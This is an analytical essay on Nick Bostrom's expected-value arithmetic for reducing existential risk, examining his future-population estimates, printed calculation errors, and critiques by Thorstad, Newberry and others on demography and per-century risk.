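# Bostrom's Calculation of the Value of Reducing Existential Risk

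## What Bostrom claimed and how the multiplication works

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, a 2013 article in the journal *Global Policy*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least as much as a hundred million human lives. A few lines later, he started from a much larger estimate of the future population and found that an even smaller reduction was worth vastly more. Both calculations multiply the number of lives the future could hold by a change in probability. People who write about the ethics of the far future, both for and against, have quoted these few sentences ever since.

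Bostrom defines an existential risk as a risk that intelligent life originating on Earth will go extinct prematurely, or that its potential for desirable development will be permanently and drastically destroyed. The term therefore also covers a civilisation that collapses and never recovers, or a global regime that permanently blocks technological progress. But if humans slowly changed into something that biologists would no longer class as *Homo sapiens*, that need not count. Bostrom reports that people who have examined the question typically put the total risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent, but he admits that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment. Because there is no measured frequency to use, "probability" here means the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on present evidence.

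Bostrom values an action whose result is uncertain by its expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. A 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, so by this standard it is better than saving one life for certain, even though it has a 90 per cent chance of saving nobody.

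### Where the argument comes from

Much of the reasoning behind the numbers predates the 2013 article. Bostrom quotes a comparison of three outcomes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he thought the difference between that war and extinction was bigger. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Survivors of the 99 per cent war could rebuild, and their descendants could live out nearly all of human history, which extinction would prevent.

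Parfit was right about what most people think. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked a British sample his question, with 80 per cent dead in place of 99. Of the 213 participants who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 50 (23 per cent) thought the gap between near-extinction and extinction was the bigger one. The share rose to about half when a short text reminded participants that survivors could recover and go on to a long future, and to 77 per cent when the text described that future as very long and better than today in every way. The shares in an American sample were lower but followed the same order. The results show that people's answers depend on how much future they think there is to lose and how good they expect it to be, but they don't show which gap is bigger.

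Bostrom first put numbers on the loss in "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper in the journal *Utilitas*. Stars are burning while nobody uses their energy, and on the paper's most cautious estimate, each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies forfeits more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed for anyone who wants as much total well-being as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas anything people do now could realistically shift the date of colonisation by only years or decades. If the usable future runs for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years forfeits 1 per cent of it, and an extra percentage point of existential risk forfeits the same share in expectation. Bostrom therefore estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

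The 2003 paper's conclusion is more mixed for someone who cares only about people who already exist, because those people age and die while everyone waits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calls this standpoint "person-affecting" and contrasts it with an "impersonal" one, which also counts all the future people whose existence depends on our choices. In an online discussion of that paper, he says the 2003 and 2013 papers mostly work out what follows from the impersonal standpoint, and defends this as normal for philosophers, who need not fully endorse a position to explore its implications.

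### The assumptions about value

Bostrom states his assumptions about value in the 2013 article before doing any arithmetic. He assumes that lives usually have significant positive value and that their values add up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that the value of a life of given quality and length doesn't depend on when it is lived, or on whether the person already exists or will exist only as a result of what we do.

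The multiplication depends on all of these assumptions. If future lives were on balance bad, a bigger future would be worse. If the values of lives did not add up, 10^16 lives would not be worth 10^16 times as much as one. If later lives counted for less, or if people counted for nothing until they were born, most of the total would disappear. Bostrom calls the assumptions a simplified version of one important class of moral theories and says they could be relaxed, but he confines himself to "the simplest case" and doesn't try to prove them. A later section describes critics' objections to them.

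### One millionth of one percentage point

The first calculation uses the lowest of the article's population estimates, which leaves out both space settlement and digital minds (minds that run on computers). It puts the future at 10^16 lives, a 1 followed by sixteen zeros, on the supposition that a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years. The steps are these:

- One percentage point is one hundredth, or 10^-2.
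- One millionth of one percentage point is 10^-6 × 10^-2 = 10^-8, or one chance in a hundred million.
- 10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives.

That is a hundred million lives, or in Bostrom's words "at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives". He writes "at least" because he takes 10^16 as a lower bound.

The calculation does not include the present level of risk because it cancels out. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe and *V* the number of future lives if there is none. If no lives follow a catastrophe, the expected number of future lives is (1 − *p*) × *V*. Lowering *p* by an amount *d* raises the expected number to (1 − *p* + *d*) × *V*, an increase of *d* × *V* whatever *p* was. For example, if *V* is 10^16, the risk is 20 per cent and *d* is 10^−8, the expected number rises from 8 × 10^15 to 8.0000001 × 10^15, an increase of 10^8.

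The cancelling works only if the cut is absolute, meaning that it is subtracted from the probability itself. In everyday talk, a cut in risk is more often relative, a fraction of the existing risk. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) gives the example of a 20 per cent relative cut, which takes a risk from 10 per cent to 8 per cent, and a 20 per cent absolute cut, which takes it from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. Thorstad points out that Bostrom's claim makes sense only if he means an absolute cut, and the phrase "percentage point" suggests the same. The table applies both readings to 10^16 lives.

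| Risk before the cut | Absolute cut of 10^-8: expected lives | Share of the risk this removes | Relative cut of 10^-8: expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 million | 1 part in 20 million | 20 million |
| 1% | 100 million | 1 part in a million | 1 million |
| 0.01% | 100 million | 1 part in 10,000 | 10,000 |

Confusing the two readings changes the result by only a factor of five or so when the risk is high, but by much more when the risk is small. If a hazard has a one in a billion chance of ending civilisation, no work on it can achieve an absolute reduction of 10^-8, because eliminating the hazard would lower the total risk by only 10^-9.

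Thorstad repeats the first multiplication and accepts the arithmetic, but he argues that the cut in existential risk is much harder to achieve than it sounds.

### A slip of ten billion

For the second calculation Bostrom brings in digital minds spread across the reachable universe, which raises the estimate to 10^52 lives of ordinary length. He allows that the figure may be wrong and gives it only a 1 per cent chance of being correct. In effect the other 99 per cent counts for nothing, which is a cautious way to treat it. He then takes a cut of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point:

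- 10^52 lives × 10^-2 = 10^50 expected lives.
- The cut is 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2 = 10^-20.
- 10^50 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives.

On page 19 of the printed journal, however, Bostrom writes that the reduction in risk is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10^11 × 10^9 = 10^20 lives. This understates his own result by a factor of 10^10, or ten billion.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed this and at first assumed the mistake was their own. Another user checked the calculation and also got 10^30. Someone else wondered whether Bostrom had meant the old British billion, a million million. In that case the multiplication gives 10^24 lives but the wording means 10^26, so the printed result would still be wrong, by being a hundred times too high.

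Meanwhile the printed figure had travelled. The journalist Dylan Matthews repeated it in a critique of effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), a reply to Matthews on Scott Alexander's blog, quoted the passage without remarking on the sum. Matthews also restated it as saving "100 billion more lives" than preventing the genocide of a billion people. That is about 10^11 lives, so a result that should have been 10^30 had now shrunk twice. (A separate example in the same passage, 10^52 lives times a probability of 10^-17, comes out correctly at 10^35.)

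The mistake doesn't weaken Bostrom's case, since the correct figure supports it more strongly. But it is a little unnerving that a published number can be wrong by a factor of ten billion without affecting how the argument around it reads.

### What Bostrom concludes

Bostrom draws two conclusions from the sums. The first, which he introduces with "One might consequently argue", is that even the tiniest reduction of existential risk has a greater expected value than any "ordinary" good provided with certainty, such as the direct benefit of saving a billion lives.

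The cautious, Earth-bound estimate of 10^16 future lives doesn't support the claim that even the tiniest cut in risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. On that estimate, a cut of one millionth of one percentage point is worth 10^8 lives, a tenth of a billion, and the break-even cut is 10^-7. The claim depends on the larger estimate, which includes digital lives. With 10^50 expected lives, the break-even cut is 10^-41, smaller than any probability people use. Even then, "the tiniest" is imprecise, because for any finite number of future lives, some cut is too small to be worth a billion lives. A reader who accepts the Earth-bound estimate but rejects the digital one can therefore accept the first calculation and still reject this conclusion.

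Bostrom's second conclusion is that the indirect effect of saving a billion lives on existential risk, "positive or negative", is almost certainly larger than the direct benefit. Saving that many people would change the world in many ways, some of which would raise or lower the risk. On the cautious estimate, the indirect effect is larger if it changes the total risk by more than 10^-7, or one part in ten million, which is a small change for an event involving a billion people. If the indirect effect is larger and nobody knows whether it would raise or lower the risk, the calculation alone can't establish that saving a billion people is good on balance. In a footnote to these two conclusions, Bostrom concedes that this kind of moral theory has important unresolved problems with infinite values and extremely small chances, which he leaves aside.

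From this, Bostrom draws a practical rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the principle of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad, but maxipok depends on how likely catastrophe is. No action can eliminate existential risk entirely, so the worst case is always impending extinction, and maximin implies that everyone should enjoy the time left by partying.

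Bostrom limits the rule in two ways. It applies only when people act out of "an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole", which excludes most everyday actions. It is also at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", because there are clearly moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. He recommends it as an aid to setting priorities because unrestricted altruism is too scarce to use on projects that do much less good. He goes further in the list of policy implications on the article's first page, where he writes that "a moral case can be made" for ranking existential risk reduction strictly above every other global public good.

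## How the numbers of future lives were reached

Bostrom's 2013 article gives three estimates of how many people could live in the future: on Earth alone, on planets throughout the reachable universe, and as digital minds. He puts the inputs for the larger two in endnotes, so readers can redo the calculations. All three count the lives that the available resources would allow.

The Earth-bound estimate is a billion people multiplied by a billion years, which gives 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. The assumed population is conservative, at about an eighth of the present one, but the assumed length of time is much less so.

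### Planets and computers

For people living on other planets, Bostrom starts from the furthest distance that anything leaving Earth could reach before the expansion of the universe carries the rest away. He puts it at 4.74 gigaparsecs, about 15 billion light-years. He also gives the density of ordinary matter and a "luminosity ratio of stars" of about 100, which produces his result if it means one star for every hundred solar masses of matter. The steps are then:

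- A sphere of that radius has a volume of about 1.3 × 10^79 cubic metres.
- At 4.55 × 10^-28 kilograms per cubic metre, it contains 6 × 10^51 kilograms of matter, or 3 × 10^21 times the mass of the Sun.
- Dividing by 100 gives 3 × 10^19 stars.
- If one star in 1,000 has a habitable planet, there are 3 × 10^16 such planets.
- A billion people on each for a billion years gives 3 × 10^34 life-years.

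Bostrom prints this as 10^34 life-years, which is 10^32 lives.

For digital minds, Bostrom uses the same stars but assumes that computers surround them. He assumes that one star can power 10^42 operations per second, that a human brain performs 10^17 operations per second, and that stars last 5 billion years on average. Each star could then run 10^25 minds at once. Multiplying by 3 × 10^19 stars and 5 × 10^9 years gives 1.5 × 10^54 life-years, or about 10^52 lives. In the biological estimate, only a million people live around the average star, which explains nearly all of the gap between the two totals.

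*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) had already used both computing figures. The 10^42 comes from an unpublished manuscript by the futurist Robert Bradbury, who assumed advanced nanotechnology. The 10^17 is towards the high end of the estimates Bostrom cites. *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gets 10^16 by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses each and 100 operations per synapse per second, and calls this a "handwavy estimate". Nobody knows how much computation a mind requires, so any figure for it could be wrong by several powers of ten.

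The printed article contains another slip one page before the slip of ten billion described above. Bostrom equates the 10^54 life-years with 10^71 computational operations, but his inputs imply about 5 × 10^78. Multiplying operations per second by a star's lifetime in years gives 10^71, but this leaves out the roughly 32 million seconds in a year. The number of life-years is still correct because the brain's speed is also per second, so the seconds cancel.

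### How much the inputs matter

Bostrom admits that several of the astronomical inputs are debatable but says that changing them by a few powers of ten would make little difference. The table shows the effect of making each input a thousand times less favourable.

| Change | Lives on Earth | Biological lives in space | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^16 | 10^32 | 10^52 |
| 1,000 times fewer stars | 10^16 | 10^29 | 10^49 |
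| Habitable planets 1,000 times rarer | 10^16 | 10^29 | 10^52 |
| 1,000 times fewer people per planet | 10^13 | 10^29 | 10^52 |
| A thousandth of the time | 10^13 | 10^29 | 10^49 |
| Computers 1,000 times slower | 10^16 | 10^32 | 10^49 |
| Minds need 1,000 times more computation | 10^16 | 10^32 | 10^49 |
| All of the above | 10^10 | 10^20 | 10^40 |
| Digital minds impossible, or without experience | 10^16 | 10^32 | 0 |

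(The reachable distance is a special case. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a distance only ten times shorter would leave a thousand times fewer stars.)

Bostrom is right about the two larger estimates. Even if every input is wrong at once, the digital estimate is still 10^40. The Earth-bound estimate is much more sensitive to error, since two inputs that are each wrong by a factor of a thousand would reduce it to roughly the number of people alive today.

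The last row of the table assumes that a computer can support a mind that feels, which a more careful count of the stars cannot settle. If that assumption is false, the largest remaining estimate is 10^32 lives. Bostrom's second calculation, with its 1 per cent credence and 10^-20 reduction in risk, would then yield ten billion lives instead of 10^30. Other civilisations could also have settled part of the region first, and Bostrom noted in 2003 that this is harder to rule out for a larger region.

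### The larger figures in *Superintelligence*

A year after the article, Bostrom published higher estimates in the book *Superintelligence*, of 10^35 biological lives and 10^58 digital ones. The biological estimate is a thousand times the article's, which was 10^34 life-years, or 10^32 lives.

Most of that increase comes from Bostrom's new assumption that one star in ten has a habitable planet, up from one in a thousand. He also uses more stars. Pablo (2022), in a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Bostrom's range as 10^18 to 10^20 stars, and the top of that range reproduces his result: 10^20 stars × 0.1 × 10^16 lives = 10^35.

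The digital estimate rises mainly because Bostrom replaces Bradbury's computers with ones that run close to the physical limit of energy efficiency. Each star now powers 10^47 operations per second, a hundred thousand times more than before. He also assumes that stars shine for about 30 billion years, but he allows ten times as much computation for each brain, which lowers the estimate. *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading guide to the book, gives the resulting total as 10^85 operations. This is fourteen orders of magnitude more than the article's printed 10^71, but more than half of that difference comes from the seconds missing from the article's figure.

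### From possible lives to expected lives

A planet that could support 10^16 lives might support far fewer. The argument depends on the expected number of lives, meaning possible lives weighted by the probability that people actually live them. Bostrom moves quickly from possible lives to expected lives. He first writes that the "potential" exists for at least 10^16 lives on Earth, and two paragraphs later that the "expected loss" from an existential catastrophe is greater than the value of 10^16 lives.

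Bostrom says that the expected loss from an existential catastrophe is greater than 10^16 lives. If the Earth-bound future were the only one possible, the loss would come close to that figure only if people were practically certain to use the whole of that future once they had avoided the catastrophe. A 10 per cent chance of 10^16 lives is 10^15 expected lives. Even if people were certain to use all of it, the loss would equal 10^16 lives but not exceed it.

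Larger futures can make up the shortfall. If Earth held ten billion people for the billion years, a 10 per cent chance of that future would be enough. Futures beyond Earth need much smaller probabilities. A credence of 10^-16 in the 10^32 biological lives contributes 10^16 expected lives, and so does a credence of 10^-36 in the 10^52 digital ones. Hardly anyone would claim to be sure enough that digital minds are impossible to assign a credence lower than 10^-36.

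Bostrom's conclusion may well be true, but if it requires a tiny credence in space settlement or digital minds, the cautious figure depends on the bold one. A sceptic who excludes both possibilities has to ask how likely humanity is to survive on Earth for a billion years.

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, tried to estimate the expected number of future lives directly and found no serious earlier attempt. For each of several scenarios, Newberry multiplies an estimate of how long humanity would last by an estimate of how many people could live per century. An online model then weights the scenarios by the credences the reader enters.

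On Earth, Newberry takes the duration from the fossil record and other evidence about natural extinction. Mammal species typically last between one and ten million years, for example, and Newberry settles on a million for humans. Human-made dangers could cut this to nothing at worst, whereas technology that protects us could extend it by hundreds of millions of years, so Newberry considers a million years conservative. For the population, Newberry uses 11 billion, then the United Nations projection for 2100. Further out the limit is energy: the Sun emits about two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth, and a digital mind might run on 20 watts, like a brain. These are the main results, rounded as Newberry rounds them:

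| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, judging by *Homo sapiens* so far | 10^3 | 10^10 | 10^13 |
| Earth, judging by other mammals | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, judging by mass extinctions | 10^6 | 10^10 | 10^16 |
| Earth, digital | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, digital | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
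| Milky Way, digital | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |
| Reachable universe | 10^10 | 10^35 | 10^45 |
| Reachable universe, digital | 10^10 | 10^44 | 10^54 |

Bostrom's "most conservative" estimate of 10^16 future lives matches the highest of Newberry's biological estimates for Earth. Newberry's preferred figure is 10^14, a hundred times lower. With that figure, reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth a million lives, rather than the hundred million Bostrom calculates.

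Newberry's central estimate across all scenarios is about 10^30 lives, but it is hard to see how the table leads to that figure. A one-in-a-million credence in settling the Milky Way contributes 10^30 lives by itself, and a 1 per cent credence in biological settlement of the reachable universe would contribute 10^43. An average of 10^30 therefore requires tiny weights on the large scenarios, yet Newberry argues that dismissing them would be overconfident.

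The figure for a hypothetical sceptical reader is more clearly wrong. This reader sees a 1 in 10,000 chance that humanity settles the Solar System and no chance that it goes further, and expects a trillionth of future resources to support digital minds, which use resources a billion times more efficiently. Newberry gives the result as 10^28 lives. But 10^-4 × 10^27 is 10^23, and the digital minds add only a thousandth to that (10^-12 × 10^9). Even if the sceptic were certain of settling the Solar System, the answer would be about 10^27. The corrected 10^23 is still ten million times Bostrom's Earth-bound figure, so the error doesn't change the qualitative conclusion. But Newberry describes the report as a working draft that probably contains errors, so its figures need checking.

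Newberry also considers the doomsday argument, according to which our place in the order of births makes it unlikely that vast numbers of people will be born after us. Newberry judges this argument too contested to overturn the estimates.

### Will people fill the space?

Bostrom and Newberry both multiply a period of time by the number of people that some place could support. Thorstad objects that demographers don't forecast populations this way. When food was the main limit, populations did grow as large as their food supply allowed, but people in industrial societies choose to have far fewer children than they could feed. The average was over five children per woman in 1965 and about 2.3 when Thorstad wrote.

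Thorstad relies on projections by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears. If fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, no more than 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if no catastrophe happens. A rate of 1.8 gives about 30 billion. On those figures, Bostrom's cut of 10^-8 in existential risk is worth 200 to 300 lives.

The total is so small because 1.66 births per woman is below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population steady. At that rate, each generation is roughly four-fifths the size of the one before. The present generation and all its successors then add up to about five times the present generation (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on), whether humanity lasts ten thousand years or a billion. Bostrom's billion years would raise the total substantially only if fertility returned to replacement level at some point and stayed there.

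Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term population projections*, report that unless birth rates recover, four-fifths of all human births have already happened. Spears and Geruso (2023), in *With a Whimper*, add that a much smaller population might be easier to wipe out. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026), Geruso and Spears report that where the average number of children women have over their lifetimes has fallen to a low level, it has not recovered. They find that policies to encourage births can change annual birth rates without much changing this lifetime average.

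Recent forecasts agree that the world's population will peak but disagree about when. In *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the United Nations put the chance of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. Buchholz (2026), in *Global population growth is slowing*, gives the UN's projected peak as 10.3 billion in 2084. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of 9 billion in 2056, according to a report by the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻, *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026).

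Forecasts diverge quickly after the population peaks. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), published by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, describes projections to 2300 by Samir KC, a researcher there. KC's central scenario has 4.2 billion people in 2300, but the others range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. All are at or above the billion that Bostrom assumes. The conflict with his estimate is over what happens after 2300, which is less than a millionth of the way through his billion years.

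This makes extrapolation risky in both directions. Groups who keep having large families could come to make up most of the population. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling even in the highest-fertility groups, that children don't reliably inherit their parents' norms, and that such a shift would take many centuries, during which norms could change. A million people growing at half a per cent a year would become a billion in about 1,400 years, but it is unclear whether any group could sustain that growth. Thorstad is also sceptical that technology will raise fertility, since washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours haven't stopped the decline so far.

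Even if people fill every place they reach, they may spread slowly. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, humanity expands at a tenth of the speed of light. Thorstad changes the model so that colonists spend a thousand years filling each planet before moving on to a star five light-years away. They would then expand at a twentieth of the speed, so the region settled after any given time would have 1/8,000 of the volume.

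The objection has little bearing on digital minds, which Thorstad sets aside because their populations might behave quite differently. Copying a program doesn't depend on anyone wanting a larger family. The objection therefore weakens the Earth-bound estimate most, which Bostrom presents as the safest.

Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that the expected number can be huge even if the projections are probably right. The blogger doubts that our descendants will use space to create as many happy minds as possible. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that they will, the expected total is still 10^50 lives, down from 10^52. The same reasoning applies to life on Earth. A 1 per cent chance of 10^16 lives is 10^14 expected lives, thousands of times more than the 20 to 30 billion in the demographic projection. Any chance above about three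 in a million gives more expected lives than that projection.

The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has derived the 1 per cent from anything. One commenter on the post, Arepo, points out that in ordinary life the chance of a payoff often shrinks as the promised payoff grows. Bentham's Bulldog answers that this would cancel out the size of the future only if the chance shrank in proportion to it, and that we can't be certain it does. Thorstad's position allows for outcomes between the extremes, since someone can doubt that humanity will dwindle without expecting it to fill the planet, let alone the galaxy. Anyone who accepts the reply also has to accept that nearly all the expected lives come from a future they are 99 per cent sure will not happen.

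## How much of the future a small cut in risk secures

For a billion people to live on Earth for as long as the planet allows, humanity would have to survive ten million centuries, and surviving this one doesn't ensure that it survives the rest. Thorstad argues that Bostrom's calculation obscures how hard it is to survive that long.

### One century's risk and the risk over all of them

Thorstad distinguishes two ways of stating a risk that keeps coming back. Period risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe within one stretch of time, here a century. Cumulative risk is the probability of at least one such catastrophe over the whole future under consideration. If the period risk is *r* in every century, humanity survives *N* centuries with probability (1 − *r*)^*N*, and therefore:

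cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*

If the risk of existential catastrophe is 1 per cent per century, the chance that one occurs is 63 per cent over a hundred centuries and more than 99.99 per cent over a thousand.

Bostrom multiplies a 10^-8 reduction in existential risk by 10^16 lives. This calculation is correct only if the reduction is in cumulative risk. His wording allows that reading, but Thorstad calls the claim misleading.

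Thorstad's reason is that such a cut leaves humanity with at least a 10^-8 chance of lasting ten million centuries. If the risk *r* is the same in every century, it can then be no higher than about 1.8 × 10^-6. (The working paper gives 1.6 × 10^-6, which would make the survival chance nearer 10^-7.) Thorstad concludes that, for anyone who puts this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent, the apparently tiny reduction could mean making every century about a hundred thousand times safer.

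The cut needed is enormous only if one expects later centuries to be dangerous. If the risk were already one in a million per century, humanity would have a 0.0045 per cent chance of lasting the billion years, and lowering each century's risk by about one part in 45,000 would add the required 10^-8 to that chance.

Thorstad also doubts that anyone alive today can do much about cumulative risk. We may be able to make this century safer, and perhaps the next few, but we can hardly affect the millionth. One century with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe adds as much cumulative risk as a hundred thousand centuries with a risk of one in a million each, so a few careless generations could undo the work of all the others. Each generation bears only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, and none can punish later generations for carelessness.

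### A cut in this century's risk

Suppose somebody lowers this century's risk by 10^-8 and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. If the population is a steady one billion and each person lives for a hundred years, each century contains a billion lives. If the risk in each later century is 20 per cent, humanity survives the next century with probability 0.8, the next two with probability 0.64, and so on. These probabilities add up to 4, so surviving this century leads to four more centuries on average, or 4 billion lives. Lowering this century's risk by 10^-8 therefore adds 40 lives in expectation.

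| Risk in each later century | Expected later centuries | Expected later lives | Lives gained by the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 4 × 10^9 | 40 |
| 1% | 99 | 10^11 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 10^12 | 10,000 |
| One in a million | 1 million | 10^15 | 10 million |
| None | 10 million | 10^16 | 100 million |

Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives appears only in the bottom row. In the top row, the cut does more for people who already exist than for future people. Extinction would kill about 8 billion existing people, so reducing its probability by 10^-8 prevents 80 deaths in expectation.

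The expected lives in the first three rows match a table in which Thorstad recalculates several published estimates. There, the length of the possible future matters little once the risk is substantial. The philosopher William MacAskill imagines ten billion people on Earth for 500 million years, while an estimate that he and Hilary Greaves use assumes one million years. The first future is 500 times as long, but at 20 per cent risk each contains 4 × 10^10 expected lives. Even at 0.1 per cent, the two are equal, at 10^13.

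Thorstad's figures for space are much higher, with 4 × 10^25 expected lives in the Milky Way even at a risk of 20 per cent per century. But they rest on the deliberately generous assumption that the galaxy's population is spread evenly over time from the start. Reaching the far side of the galaxy would take more than a thousand centuries even at the speed of light, and the chance of surviving that long at 20 per cent risk per century is about 10^-97.

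### Why higher risk makes the cut worth less

People often argue for work on existential risk by saying that the risk is alarmingly high. The table suggests that this can backfire, as Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, had already argued. *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad's later paper on the same problem, sets out the mathematics. Let each century have value *v* and each carry the same risk *r*. An absolute cut of *f* in this century's risk is then worth *fv*/*r*, so it is worth a hundred times more when the risk is 0.2 per cent than when it is 20 per cent. (In the worked example the formula gives 50 lives at 20 per cent instead of 40, because it also counts the lives of the present century.)

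Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*, where *v* is the value of one century, however high the risk is. Eliminating the risk altogether would therefore be worth exactly one extra century, or a billion lives in the example. That is a great deal of good, but far less than 10^16 lives.

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Both could expect a long and happy life if they survived. The first should spend heavily on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

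Thorstad then tries assumptions more favourable to Bostrom's argument. Cutting the risk in every century by 90 per cent, from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, would be worth 45 extra centuries. If instead the value of a century grew with the cube of time, as it might for a civilisation spreading through space, cutting risk would be worth more, especially if the risk is low. A 10 per cent relative cut in this century's risk would then be worth about 60 times as much as the present century if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 75 million times as much if it is 0.2 per cent.

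These points concern the value of a cut of a given size. Thorstad notes in passing that cuts may be harder to achieve when the risk is already low, which would again favour the pessimists.

The same reasoning applies to work on a single danger. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost of saving a year of life by spending $250 billion to reduce biological risks by 1 per cent, and their most favourable figure was 12.5 cents. Thorstad points out that people saved from a pandemic may still die in some other catastrophe. He finds that the cost rises to $50 if the total risk is 20 per cent per century, and to $250 if the spending also reduces biological risk only in this century. His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life.

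### The time of perils

The calculation so far has held the risk constant for ever. Many people who think existential risk is high today expect it to fall soon to a very low level and stay there, a view known as the time of perils hypothesis. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea that a young technological civilisation either destroys itself or learns to control its powers.

Bostrom gives his own reasons for expecting this later in the 2013 article. He thinks the danger may be very low once humanity reaches technological maturity, meaning abilities close to the best that are physically achievable. By then we would have self-sustaining colonies in space, so no disaster on one planet could kill everyone. We would also have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent minds, or at least their advice, to help us foresee trouble. The remaining danger might come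 mainly from outside, for instance from hostile extraterrestrials. Bostrom himself says that we have to estimate the later risk to know how much we gain by reducing today's, which is the point Thorstad's objection depends on.

But Bostrom doesn't include that estimate in the calculation, and his reasons don't apply well to the cautious figure. The Earth-bound future excludes space colonies by definition, and its figure of a billion people for a billion years doesn't assume superintelligent advice or a completed stock of technology. If these people stay on Earth because they never become able to leave, Bostrom classifies their situation as "permanent stagnation", a kind of existential catastrophe.

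How much the hypothesis helps depends on when the danger ends and how completely. This table continues the worked example, with a 20 per cent risk in each perilous century.

| Perilous centuries, including this one | Gain if later risk is 0.1% | Gain if later risk is one in a million | Gain if there is no later risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,000 lives | 8 million | 80 million |
| 10 | 1,400 | 1.3 million | 13 million |
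| 50 | 40 | 220 | 1,800 |

Bostrom's estimate of a hundred million lives falls by a fifth if there is only one more dangerous century followed by complete safety, but nearly all of it is lost if there are fifty dangerous centuries.

Thorstad therefore asks why the danger should end both soon and almost completely, and finds the usual answers unconvincing. One answer is that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad replies that even if all nations acted as one, the largest would care about at most twenty times as many people as they do now, and the risk has to fall by much more than a factor of twenty. Another answer comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, in whose economic model richer societies spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in this model comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists blame technology, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous,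 since a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards Earth.

Space settlement mostly protects us against natural risks, which are a small part of the total. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the natural risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in ten thousand and the total risk at one in six. A colony on Mars would protect humanity well against an asteroid, but Thorstad doubts that it would stop an engineered disease or a hostile artificial intelligence that had already taken over the Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but we are thousands of years from building them.

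These are reasonable doubts, but Thorstad leaves out what may be the most important argument, which is that artificial intelligence could end the time of perils, for example if one well-designed system were given the power to manage every other risk. He sets this possibility aside in a footnote because a single paper has no room for it. Bostrom's appeal to superintelligent advice is a similar argument, and so are the replies that follow.

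### A small chance of lasting safety

In December 2025, Bentham's Bulldog replied that it is enough to give the time of perils some credence, without believing in it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a state of almost no risk is possible and, if it is, a 10 per cent chance that humanity, having escaped one catastrophe, survives long enough to reach it. These two chances together cut the value of reducing risk only about a hundredfold. In the worked example, that leaves a million lives (10^8 × 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 40 if the risk stays at 20 per cent for ever.

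The second figure is not especially generous, since a 10 per cent chance of survival corresponds to ten more centuries with a 20 per cent risk in each. Most of the disagreement is about the first figure, which could be much lower without changing the result. Lasting safety would still contribute more than those 40 lives unless its overall probability fell below about four in ten million.

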